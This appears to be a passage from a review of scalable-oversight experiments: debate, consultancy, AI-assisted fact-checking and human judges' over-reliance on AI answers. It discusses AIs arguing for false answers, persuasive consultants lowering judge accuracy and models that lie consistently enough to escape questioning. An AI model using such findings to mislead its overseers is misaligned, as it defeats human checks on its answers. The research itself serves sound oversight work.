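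Accuracy and probability scores can also rank two methods differently. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, judges who read AI arguments for both answers before questioning the AI were no less accurate than the others, but their Brier scores were significantly worse.

### Does honesty pay?

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that judge accuracy is the wrong thing to measure if the purpose of oversight is to give an AI a reason to tell the truth. Their counterexample is a method they call OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to argue for on a sample of school maths problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore score higher on judge accuracy than most real oversight methods, even though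 it provides no oversight.

Their alternative is the agent score difference. The researcher runs each question twice, once with the AI arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. Each time, the researcher records how probable the judge thinks the AI's answer is:

agent score difference = ln(p when the AI argues for the truth) − ln(p when the AI argues for the falsehood)

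If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference in log probability is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. A positive difference means the AI scores higher by telling the truth. For OpenTrust the difference is exactly 0, because its judge believes truth and lies alike.

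In the invented example, judges with the explanation accept 85% of the AI's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If we treat those rates as probabilities, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.35. Unaided judges would have agreed with 70% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, for a difference of 0.56. The comparison is rough, because a proper test has the AI argue both sides of the same questions. But it suggests that the explanation weakens the AI's incentive to be honest, even when the AI is 75% accurate and the explanation makes judges more accurate. The formula doesn't include M, the AI's accuracy, so an AI can't improve the result just by being right more often.

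Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested a variant of the measure, which uses Brier scores to avoid infinite values, on 100 maths problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The difference was 1.24 when the judge relied on its own opinion and 1.23 when it read a single written argument from a stronger AI. When the judge could also question that AI, the difference fell to between 0.28 and 0.37, which the researchers take as a sign that conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. The experiment used no human judges, and one small model may be unusually easy to mislead. The measure also assumes that an AI told to lie argues much like an AI with its own reasons to lie. An average can hide a few questions on which lying is highly rewarded, so the researchers recommend that future work also examine the worst cases.

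### Choosing a baseline

Every measure needs something to compare with. Studies of AI explanations have used at least six baselines.

| Baseline | What happens | What a better score than this would show |
|---|---|---|
| No help | The judge sees only the question | The help is useful as a whole |
| Bare answer | The judge sees the AI's answer without reasons | The explanation adds something to the answer |
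| Deference | The AI's own answer stands | Judges catch more errors than they introduce |
| Assigned consultancy | One AI argues for an answer picked at random | The method beats advice that is misleading half the time |
| Open consultancy | One AI argues for the answer it would give anyway | The method beats ordinary AI advice |
| Trained open consultancy | An AI trained to convince picks the answer, which is final | The method beats an AI's prediction of what would convince the judge |

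The no-help baseline is weakest in experiments that hide a text from the judge. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues observe that a judge who reads an AI's argument about a hidden story also learns facts about it. Almost any method that passes on a few facts will beat no help, even if its reasoning is poor. Kenton and colleagues therefore added a comparison at the opposite extreme, in which the judge gets the whole text and no AI. If judges do much worse with a method than with the whole text, they would have been better off reading the text.

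Including a group that sees the AI's answer without an explanation lets researchers separate the explanation's effect from the answer's. Bansal and colleagues showed one group the AI's recommendation and confidence, and other groups the same with an explanation added. Many studies have no answer-only group. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), for example, participants checked whether court cases met the requirements for ruling against a defendant who had not responded. One group saw an AI's recommendations with citations and the other saw neither, so the design can't separate their effects. Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments with and without explanations and found no significant difference in how well people and AI performed together.

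### The consultant who is wrong half the time

Michael and colleagues introduced assigned consultancy to compare with debate. A coin flip determines which of two answers a single consultant argues for, and the judge asks questions until ready to decide. The researchers describe it as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which an AI that has learned to please its raters will defend false answers as readily as true ones.

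Assigned consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because half the time the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer. A judge who trusted the consultant completely would score 50%. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat assigned consultancy on every type of task they tried, but they warned that the coin flip probably made consultancy a weak baseline. In the invented example, assigned consultancy is the row where the AI is right 50% of the time. Judges score 62.5% there, so a new method that scored 64% would beat this baseline even though judges would do better with no help.

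Debate also differs from assigned consultancy in that the judge hears both sides and each side can rebut the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) uses two intermediate baselines to separate the effects of these two differences. In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses the case for each answer in a separate session, and the researchers average the verdicts. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together, but neither consultant has seen the other's. Any advantage of debate over double consultancy should therefore come from rebuttal.

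Assigned consultancy is still useful. Because the consultant argues for the wrong answer as often as the right one, a judge who always defers scores no better than chance, and a good score has to come from the judge's own discernment. The even split also lets researchers study both kinds of case with equal precision. Assigned consultancy can also test how well judges resist persuasion. Khan and colleagues selected consultants' arguments for how convincing they were, and found that an AI judge's accuracy fell as consultants grew more persuasive. Judges who do badly in this setting are at risk from an AI that has learned to argue for answers regardless of whether they are true, even if those judges score well with today's mostly truthful models.

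The coin flip is less suitable for predicting ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the overseer of a deployed system is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. That is a consultancy, but the model will usually argue for what it believes, or at least for what it would have said anyway, rather than for a randomly assigned answer.

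### Letting the AI choose its side

In open consultancy, the AI argues for its own answer instead of one assigned by coin flip. Kenton and colleagues selected the existing consultancy sessions in which the assigned answer matched the one the AI gave when asked directly. The AI was right in 88% of these sessions on questions about a hidden text, 84% on text questions with nothing hidden and 71% on questions with images. A judge could get the same scores by always agreeing with the AI, so open consultancy brings back the deference problem. Bowman and colleagues' experiment with a chat assistant was close to an open consultancy by this definition.

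Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, had proposed a more demanding procedure under the same name:

1. The AI picks an answer and writes a justification for it.
2. A non-expert reads both and states how likely the answer is to be right.
3. Training uses that probability as the AI's reward.
4. After training, the AI picks an answer to each new question, and its choice is final.

If the best case for the truth is more convincing than the best case for a falsehood, even an AI with bad intentions learns to argue for the truth, because that scores higher. This only works if the non-expert ignores the fact that the AI chose which side to argue. Otherwise they might come to trust every choice, and the AI would get the top score whatever it said.

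Training makes the baseline harder to beat because it averages out variation in individual judgments. Suppose that true answers are only slightly more convincing than false ones on average, and that reactions to individual arguments vary a lot. A debate judge, who compares one argument from each side, will be right only slightly more than half the time. An AI that can't predict the reaction to a particular argument does best by always choosing the true side. In this idealised model, debate scores about 50% and trained open consultancy 100%. Roger gave a 70% chance that trained open consultancy would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on the QuALITY story questions.

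One of the researchers behind the earlier consultancy experiments replied that they had never meant the 50/50 version as a practical way to answer questions. They wanted to measure how much useful information each method gave the judge. If the AI were right 90% of the time, a judge could score 90% by deferring to it, which would leave little room to see a difference between methods. The researcher also thought trained open consultancy should compete with a debate in which the AI also chooses its side. Roger accepted assigned consultancy as a "debugging baseline" for people trying to make debate work, rather than for people looking for the best way to use an untrusted AI.

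Another respondent disputed the assumption that truth is more convincing. He said he could write plausible arguments that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a non-expert who saw only one of them would accept it. In a debate, the judge would see both and have to choose. If truth and falsehood are equally convincing, a dishonest AI in open consultancy can pick the wrong answer every time, while a coin flip would be right half the time. Roger agreed that debate would probably do better with very capable AIs, but thought that when and on which tasks this starts to matter was an open empirical question.

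Recchia and colleagues used a consultant without special training as the baseline and reported that even this was hard to beat reliably. In their first study, aided judges scored 71%, while deferring to the AI would have scored 75%. A method that fails to beat an untrained consultant is unlikely to beat one trained to convince.

### Before and after, or two groups

In a before-and-after design, each judge answers a question alone and then again with the AI's help. Differences in ability largely cancel out, because each judge is compared with themselves. If a person's two scores have a correlation of 0.5, this design needs about a quarter as many people as one with separate groups. It also shows how many judges changed their answers in each direction, which can't be worked out from average accuracy. If accuracy falls from 60% to 40%, 20 judges in 100 may have switched from right to wrong and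 none from wrong to right, or 35 may have switched to wrong and 15 to right. But judges might do better on the second attempt because they have had longer to think. To rule this out, a study needs a group that answers twice without help.

A between-group design avoids the problem by randomly assigning people to different conditions. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, the two groups worked in separate rooms without knowing about each other, and each participant reviewed 12 randomly assigned cases. The procedure can still affect the groups differently. Each case had a ten-minute limit, after which the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. If the AI made people faster, the group without it would have more of these automatic approvals, and a difference in speed would look like a difference in judgment.

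The groups also need to work at the same time. Jain and colleagues measured unaided raters on the same set of sentences in two waves, and average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% as the pool gained practice. Comparing aided raters from the second wave with unaided raters from the first would have credited the AI with more than seven points that came from practice. For their main comparison, they ran a new unaided group alongside the nine aided ones. But they compared a later test of one kind of help with unaided ratings from the first wave, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Michael and colleagues had less control. They began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy baseline only in June, and their participants changed over time. Practice may well have favoured consultancy, which would make debate's advantage look smaller than it was, but the change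 in participants could have favoured either method.

Judges also learn from feedback. Michael and colleagues showed judges the right answer after every session so that they would improve. Khan and colleagues withheld it after the training phase so that performance would stay steady over the 47 questions each judge answered.

### Repeated judges, rare errors and plans made in advance

Two hundred judgments from ten people contain less information than two hundred judgments from two hundred people, because a gullible judge is likely to be fooled repeatedly. Reusing questions causes the same problem, since one misleading question can fool everyone who sees it. Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions from 19 participants and tested for differences as if all the sessions were independent, which they acknowledge is not strictly true. Their main comparison between debate and consultancy had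 a p-value of 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. If repetition had increased the statistical uncertainty (the variance) by just 10%, the p-value would have risen above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers ran additional checks for this reason. Repetition can also help, because when the same judges take part in both conditions, their individual peculiarities partly cancel out in the comparison.

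The standard remedy is a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of the AI together with how much individual judges and questions vary. It needs a lot of data. Recchia and colleagues had 192 participants answer four questions each from a pool of 192, which gave only about four judgments per question. Some of their mixed-effects models failed to produce a stable estimate, so they also reported simpler versions. A simpler alternative is to widen the margins of error to allow for repeated answers by the same person, as in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), an experiment on reporting illegal online content.

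Recchia and colleagues chose a sample size of 192 participants to give their study 85% power, meaning an 85% chance of detecting a small difference between aided judges and the AI alone if one existed. They also made the AI's direct answer right on exactly three of each person's four questions, so the baseline score for always deferring to the AI was 75%, with no sampling error.

Over-reliance takes more data to detect as AI improves, because only the AI's mistakes reveal it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the invented drop from 60% to 40%, a study needs about 95 independent judgments of wrong answers in each group. That requires about 190 judgments per group if the AI is right half the time, 380 if it is right 75% of the time, and 2,350 if it is right 96% of the time. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* avoided this problem by planting errors, giving each of the 300 people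 with AI assistance one faulty suggestion about illegal content and one correct one. Small differences between good scores take even more data to detect. Distinguishing the invented judges' 73.75% from the 75% for deferring would take nearly 10,000 judgments, so a typical study that finds "no significant difference" from deference has not shown that judges match it.

With so many measures and baselines, researchers could also run several tests and publish only the one that worked. Five independent tests of a useless method have a 23% chance of producing at least one statistically significant result at the 0.05 level. Researchers can counter this with preregistration, publishing their hypotheses, analysis and rules for excluding participants before they see the data. For oversight experiments, the plan should also name the baseline. Recchia and colleagues registered separate predictions that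 judges would improve with the AI's help and that they would outperform the AI. Only the first prediction held. They also disclosed that they later changed parts of the plan to correct logical errors.

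## Judges who question or check a single AI

The simplest kind of help is a conversation, in which the judge can freely question an AI that may know the answer before deciding. In a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, judges who did this scored higher than both the AI alone and judges without help. Recchia and colleagues later examined the transcripts and found a less encouraging explanation for part of that success. In their own two experiments, judges did no better than if they had accepted the AI's answer every time.

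### Ten people and a chat assistant

Bowman and colleagues hired ten people through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, and assigned five to each of two tasks. They later left one person from each group out of the results. One task used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions mostly from practice exams for school pupils, students and professionals. The other used the QuALITY story questions with a five-minute limit. Each participant answered 100 questions with the assistant and a different 100 without it. Participants earned at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers.

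The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained with human feedback to be helpful. Participants could ask it anything. They could also erase its memory of the conversation, which was useful because the model tended not to contradict its earlier answers.

| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed story questions (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| One participant alone | 57% | 49% |
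| Model's best result | 66% | 67% |
| One participant with the assistant | 75% | 77% |
| Four participants' pooled votes, alone | 66% | 50% |
| Four participants' pooled votes, with the assistant | 78% | 86% |

With the assistant, the average participant beat the model's best result by about ten points on both tasks. The researchers also reported gains of up to 36 points over unaided performance, but that figure is for pooled votes on the story questions. The average individual gained 18 points on the exam questions and 28 on the story questions. The model was scored on the full question sets and the participants on samples of 100 questions, so an easy sample could account for several points of their lead over the model.

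Participants developed their own strategies for using the assistant. On exam questions, they learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked for definitions before showing it the whole question, so that its answer wouldn't sway them too early. Others turned each option into a true-or-false question and reset the conversation between them to check whether the replies were consistent. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and searched the text to check that it was there.

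These methods could fail, as they did on a question about which leadership style got the most work out of people in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and two colleagues. The participant asked for background, reset the conversation and tried the options one at a time. The assistant rejected laissez-faire leadership, ranking it last and democratic leadership first. After another reset, it also rejected authoritarian leadership and ranked that last instead. The participant chose "democratic", but the correct answer was "authoritarian". The assistant's disagreement with itself about the least productive style was a clue that it was unreliable on this question, but both replies counted against the correct answer.

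On the exam questions, the assistant raised participants' average confidence from 54% to 80% and their accuracy from 57% to 75%, so they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. Their calibration error doubled from 6 to 12 points on the exam questions but fell from 17 to 7 points on the stories. The four participants' pooled votes were far too confident on both tasks. They reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 exam questions, of which about 16 were wrong, and on 89 story questions, of which about 11 were wrong. The formula for pooling votes treats the participants' opinions as independent, but all four had consulted the same model.

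Bowman and colleagues described plain chat as a trivial baseline and did not expect it to be enough to oversee more capable systems. They thought it too unreliable for high-stakes use because participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible. They also pointed out that multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the model had in effect been trained on the task. Oversight will matter most on tasks that are less like a model's training data.

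### Judges who already knew some of the answers

Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts, along with those from a replication that the same team had run with a stronger model. On exam questions, participants had sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. In the replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8 messages, and each extra message was associated with 15% lower odds. Accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages. Participants who reset the conversation at least once were also right less often, although resetting was supposed to help them catch mistakes. On the story questions, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy.

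The researchers suggest that participants answered the exam questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. An invented judge shows how far this strategy can go. Suppose she thinks she knows the answer to 40% of the questions and is right on 90% of those. She guesses on the rest and gets 35% of them right. Her unaided score is

0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.35 = 57%

Now she gets a model that is right 66% of the time, whether or not she knows the answer, and she accepts its answer whenever she would have guessed. Her score becomes

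0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.66 = 76%

Both results are within a point of the real ones, even though this judge has not evaluated any arguments. Her lead over the model is the share of questions she thinks she knows, multiplied by the difference between her accuracy and the model's on those questions. Here that is 0.40 × (0.90 − 0.66), or nearly ten points. If the model reaches 90% on those questions, her lead disappears. If it reaches 97%, overruling it puts her about three points behind. The strategy depends on people knowing things the model doesn't, but scalable oversight is meant for situations where they no longer do.

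I chose these figures to fit, so they show only that the explanation is possible.

The example was built to match the results, so it cannot show that participants behaved this way. It also uses the model's best score. If the invented judge had deferred to the model's direct answers, which were right 57% of the time, the judge would have scored only 70%, so the real participants probably also gained something from their questions.

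Longer conversations with the model ended in wrong answers more often, but this doesn't prove that talking to it did harm. Hard questions lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, so the pattern could appear even if every message helped. The roughly 400 conversations also came from only four people, so one talkative and inaccurate participant could have produced part of the pattern. A proper test would randomly limit how many messages each judge may send.

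The pooled votes are another hint that participants deferred to the model. Pooling four unaided participants' answers to the exam questions added nine points to the average individual score, but pooling four aided participants' answers added less than three. This would be expected if the aided participants all accepted the same model's answers when they didn't know their own, because they would then make the same mistakes. With only 100 questions, though, chance could explain some of the difference.

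Participants hadn't had time to read the story, so they had no answers of their own to rely on for the story questions. Recchia and colleagues accept that their explanation doesn't apply to those questions. Participants' lead over the model on them is therefore better evidence that people can check an AI's claims, at least when they have a text to search.

### Questions that judges could not already answer

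For their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions on which prior knowledge would help little. They recruited 192 judges through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each judge answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban. The judges gave a probability before chatting with the AI and a new one afterwards. They could not look anything up, and spent a median of seven minutes on each question. A tutorial described the methods that Bowman and colleagues' participants had found useful. Half of the judges also read two AI-written arguments before the chat, one for each answer.

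The chat ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers contradict themselves about which model wrote the arguments and reached 75% accuracy when answering directly. They name GPT-4 in their introduction to the experiment but GPT-3.5 in the appendix. The appendix is probably right, since it explains how they picked subjects on which GPT-3.5 scored about 75%.

Judges were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% afterwards, significantly below the model's 75%. In the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong, one for each judge, they were right 72 times, or 38%. The overall score implies that they were right about 82% of the time when the model was right. They showed some discernment, moving further towards the model's answer when it was right (enough to take someone from 50% confidence to 82%) than when it was wrong (enough to go from 50% to 69%).

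The researchers read all 72 conversations in which a judge had escaped the model's mistake:

- In 20, the model supported the correct answer during the chat, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers asked it directly.
- In 40, the judge drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both.
- In the other 12, the judge learned nothing useful, already knew the answer, used an outside source or apparently clicked the wrong option.

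Careful questioning saved the judge from error in about a fifth of the 192 cases. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that even this benefit may not last, because a judge will find no contradictions in the answers of a model that lies competently or holds a consistent false belief.

Reading arguments for both answers brought no clear overall benefit. Judges who read them scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The judges who read the arguments were significantly more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. The arguments also made judges more cautious about the model in general. This helps explain their worse Brier scores, since caution usually worsens the score when the model is right three times out of four.

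The experiment also tested a financial incentive. Half of the judges knew they could earn a £6 bonus if an AI that imitated their way of asking questions improved by at least ten percentage points on 72 similar questions. Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect on their accuracy or confidence. Nobody earned it, though one person's conversations raised the AI's score from 75% to 84.9%, a tenth of a point short. This was a weak test of whether money makes judges more careful, because the bonus rewarded a method that an AI could copy, and a judge could answer all four questions correctly without earning it.

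### Twenty minutes of research per question

Seven minutes with a chatbot gives judges little time to catch a mistake, so in their second experiment Recchia and colleagues gave judges more time, better pay and access to the web. They hired 106 British freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 a question. For each question, the freelancers gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then spent about 20 minutes researching on the web, without using any other AI, and gave a third. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. The instructions described it as correct most, but not all, of the time.

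Half of the freelancers also received research guidelines, six questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. One of the 48 problems asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The options differed in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 chose *klaku* on the grounds that *krixa* means "scream". Its guidelines gave high priority to looking up both words and low priority to considering whether Lojban had relevant idioms. This was good advice. One participant's screen recording shows that searching for the two words together led to a dictionary entry that defines *krixa* as crying out, yelling or howling.

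Across all the questions, the guidelines didn't help. Freelancers who had them scored 73% and those who didn't scored 74%, a difference that was not significant. Both groups scored about what they would have by accepting every GPT-4 answer without doing any research. The guidelines may even have done slight harm, because freelancers who had them became less confident than the others in GPT-4's right answers but just as confident in its wrong ones.

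Poor guidelines are part of the explanation. Specialists reviewed the guidelines for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and thought only 39% of them were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. Among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. Following a poor guideline also used up time that a freelancer could have spent on a better one.

The researchers ran the experiment in two waves with different pay. The 67 people in the first wave got the flat rate, while the 39 in the second got an extra $15 for each correct answer. In the first wave, people with guidelines scored significantly lower than people without them (72% against 74%). In the second, they scored 75% against 74%, which is no real difference. The bonus may have made people use the guidelines more carefully, but the instructions had also changed, and the second wave was small. People without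 guidelines scored 74% in both waves, so there is no sign that the bonus improved their judgment.

Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answers and also averaged 73%. This doesn't show that GPT-4's answers were useless, because the group was small and the researchers did not assign people to it at random. Individual scores varied so much that the true average could plausibly be anywhere from the mid-60s to the low 80s. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Scores in the main groups were much closer together. Seeing the AI's answer may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones.

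### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

When GPT-4 was wrong, reading its answer made the freelancers more confident in it, and their research then raised that confidence further when it should have lowered it. This happened with or without guidelines, and even in the wave in which they were paid for correct answers.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, favour and remember information that supports what one already believes. The freelancers began their research believing that GPT-4 was probably right. Most of the many claims in an answer are true even when its conclusion is false, and each one that a search confirmed could make the conclusion seem more likely to be right. For example, two participants accepted wrong answers from GPT-4. One, asked whether evidence was admissible, found several exceptions to the hearsay rule that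 seemed to support GPT-4's answer and saw no reason to prefer the other option. The other couldn't settle a legal question and went with GPT-4 because "more often than not, AI is correct".

Greater confidence can be reasonable rather than biased. Someone who knows that an AI is usually right and finds nothing against its answer in a 20-minute search has some reason to feel surer. Information on the web might also have supported the wrong answer more strongly on these questions, whatever the reader believed beforehand. To separate bias from reasonable inference, a study would need to compare these freelancers with people who researched the questions before seeing the AI's answers.

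Whatever the cause, the finding raises a problem for more elaborate oversight methods. Judges in the experiment saw the AI's answer before they checked it, but in practice a judge may know or guess the answer without being shown it, and lean towards it from the start. The researchers call this the implicit consultancy effect, because the judge is influenced as if a consultant had given the answer. They give the example of an evaluator who has to decide whether a powerful model's claim to share human values is truthful. The evaluator knows that the model is usually accurate, and may work for an organisation that hopes the claim is true. Neither experiment tested this effect directly. The researchers suggest that future studies show judges the AI's ordinary answer first, then test whether an oversight method can overcome the bias.

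Recchia and colleagues stress that little can be concluded from their results about scalable oversight in general. They tested two simple kinds of help on two-option questions, using models from 2023. The bias might be weaker with expert judges, or with methods stronger than a list of mediocre research questions. But they knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with open consultancy from a leading model.

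### Later studies with stronger models

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) is the most direct follow-up to the 2022 chat experiment, and is much larger. It collected 7,336 conversations in which people used an AI to answer 396 MMLU questions. The main study randomly assigned each of 650 people either GPT-4o or a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the results for people who could use the AI straight away.

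| Subject | People alone | People with GPT-4o | GPT-4o alone | People alone | People with Llama | Llama alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 78% | 92% | 99% | 81% | 86% | 88% |
| High school maths | 41% | 70% | 85% | 45% | 62% | 64% |
| College maths | 28% | 52% | 73% | 40% | 46% | 41% |
| Conceptual physics | 55% | 84% | 97% | 46% | 67% | 62% |
| Moral scenarios | 73% | 79% | 72% | 79% | 72% | 49% |

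In maths and physics, people with Llama, the weaker model, roughly matched the model's own score, while people with GPT-4o scored 7 to 21 points below GPT-4o alone. This is what one would expect if people's lead over a model shrinks as the model improves. Moral scenarios were the exception, perhaps because people were already good at them. On these, people with Llama did far better than Llama alone, but no better than people who worked alone.

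The comparison between people and the model they use depends on how researchers measure the model's own score. On high school maths, GPT-4o scored 49% when it had to reply with a single letter and 85% when it could write out its reasoning. People who used it scored 70%, which beats the first score but falls short of the second. On exam questions, Bowman and colleagues' participants scored 18 points higher than their model when it answered directly, but only 10 points higher than when it reasoned first.

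Much of the shortfall with GPT-4o arose because the model didn't give people the correct answer. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer, even though GPT-4o had answered the same question correctly 50 times out of 50 when given its full text. The model had given the person the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. People had often left out details or asked a slightly different question, partly because the website didn't let them copy and paste. A supervisor who receives a finished answer doesn't have this problem, so a chat study can underestimate how well people judge answers.

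In a pilot for the study, a bonus of ten cents per correct answer raised accuracy by about three points. Some participants in the study had to answer each question alone before they could use the AI. Those using Llama scored two to six points higher in every subject than people who went straight to the AI, but those using GPT-4o showed no consistent difference. Forming an opinion first may be more useful when the AI makes more mistakes.

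Studies of more practical tasks have also found that people using AI models often do worse than the models alone. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a trial with 1,298 members of the public. AI models working alone identified the relevant medical conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group who used any source they liked. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices had several leading models and up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. They were about four times as accurate as novices who had only the internet, but the models often did better alone.

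In these studies, people used an AI to produce an answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) is closer to supervision, because participants had to find errors in work that an AI agent had already done on a computer. With the usual display, a long record of the agent's steps, they missed small errors that had serious consequences. The researchers built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully.

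## What the judge is shown: verdict, reasoning, evidence or a list of errors

An AI that checks a fact produces search results, quotations, reasoning about them and a verdict. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind varied how much of this they showed judges, and found that judges did best with only the search results and quotations. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped most when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, judges who saw the reasoning and verdict did worse than people with no help.

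### Sending the doubtful cases to people

The model being supervised in this study was Gemini, Google's chatbot. Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from its replies to users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence might state that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three specially trained raters labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label became the ground truth.

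A second AI, trained on fact-checks that people had written, then examined each sentence in five steps:

1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searched the web for material that supported or contradicted each claim.
3. It chose short quotations as evidence, and a program confirmed that they appeared word for word in the search results.
4. It explained what the evidence implied about each claim.
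5. It gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

The AI fact-checker's verdict matched the ground truth for 87.7% of the sentences. Individual participants, who did their own research online, averaged 75.1%. Most sentences had several ratings, and taking the majority raised human accuracy to 80.6%, or 84.7% according to the paper's appendix.

People might still judge some sentences better than the AI, so the researchers used the AI's confidence to look for those sentences. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded the runs with formatting errors and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that produced that verdict. If 20 of 33 usable runs produced "accurate" as the most common verdict, the confidence would be 61%. The researchers kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the majority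 vote of the human raters.

Under this rule, people decided 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and the human majority on 71.3%. The majority got about 30 more sentences right than the AI, which raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues picked the 62% threshold after seeing which thresholds worked best on the same sentences, so the improvement could be smaller on new ones.

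### The same fact-check shown nine ways

The next experiment tested whether the fact-checker could help people with the cases where its confidence was low. It could easily have done harm, since people were already better than the AI on these cases. Jain and colleagues divided participants into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help, eight each saw a different selection from the fact-checker's output, and the last saw two complete outputs supporting opposite verdicts.

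| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row. The paper also gives 69.3% as the overall score without help, but 67.3% fits the breakdown.

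Search results and quotations raised raters' accuracy by eight points when the AI was right. The small rise when it was wrong could be due to chance, but there was no sign of harm. With the AI's reasoning and verdicts added, raters gained about 15 points when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. Showing the AI's confidence didn't solve the problem, although every confidence score on these sentences was low. Warnings in several places that the information could mislead didn't solve it either.

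Showing raters a verdict and a confidence score, without evidence or reasoning, also caused over-reliance. When raters saw only the verdict, or reasoning without a verdict, the drop in their accuracy on cases the AI got wrong was small enough that it could be due to chance. The harm was therefore clearest when a verdict came with something that seemed to support it.

Raters took longest when they used search results without the selected quotations, and these results made no difference to their accuracy, so the AI's choice of quotations seems to have mattered. The two opposing outputs made no significant difference either, perhaps because raters who saw them had twice as much text to read as any other group and ignored much of it. These raters scored 64.9% overall.

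The evidence that the quotations helped is weaker than the evidence that the full output did harm. Raters with quotations did significantly better than unaided raters (p = 0.023), but not significantly better than most of the other aided groups. With nine kinds of help tested, at least one p-value that low would occur by chance about 19% of the time if the tests were independent. All nine kinds of help also slowed raters down, so some of the benefit may come from spending longer on each sentence.

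Jain and colleagues also offered new groups of raters double their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right. The offer didn't significantly change overall accuracy, with or without help. Unaided raters did improve on the sentences that the AI got wrong, from 61.4% to 67.1%, but people who saw the reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. Among raters offered the bonus, quotations no longer gave a significant advantage (72.4% against 68.9%).

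### Where the 91.3% comes from

The researchers repeated the experiment with quotations on a larger scale to get enough ratings per sentence to combine several people's votes. The 264 participants averaged 75.1% accuracy individually on the 280 difficult sentences, and their majority vote was right on 84.5%. When those majority votes replaced the AI's least confident verdicts, accuracy on all 1,918 sentences reached 91.3%.

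| Who decides the 280 sentences | Accuracy on those sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| Majority of unaided raters | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| One rater with quotations | 75.1% | about 89.8% |
| Majority of raters with quotations | 84.5% | 91.3% |

The 89.8% figure is calculated from the other results. By that figure, a single aided rater per sentence would have achieved only a little over half of the improvement over the AI. The rest came from voting, which works only if people make different mistakes. Voting added about nine points here. It added as much on Bowman and colleagues' story questions, where participants could also check a text, but far less on their exam questions. People who read evidence and reach their own conclusions may make more varied mistakes than people who accept the same verdict.

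Some of the gain may also reflect practice. In a third wave with practised raters, quotations no longer helped.

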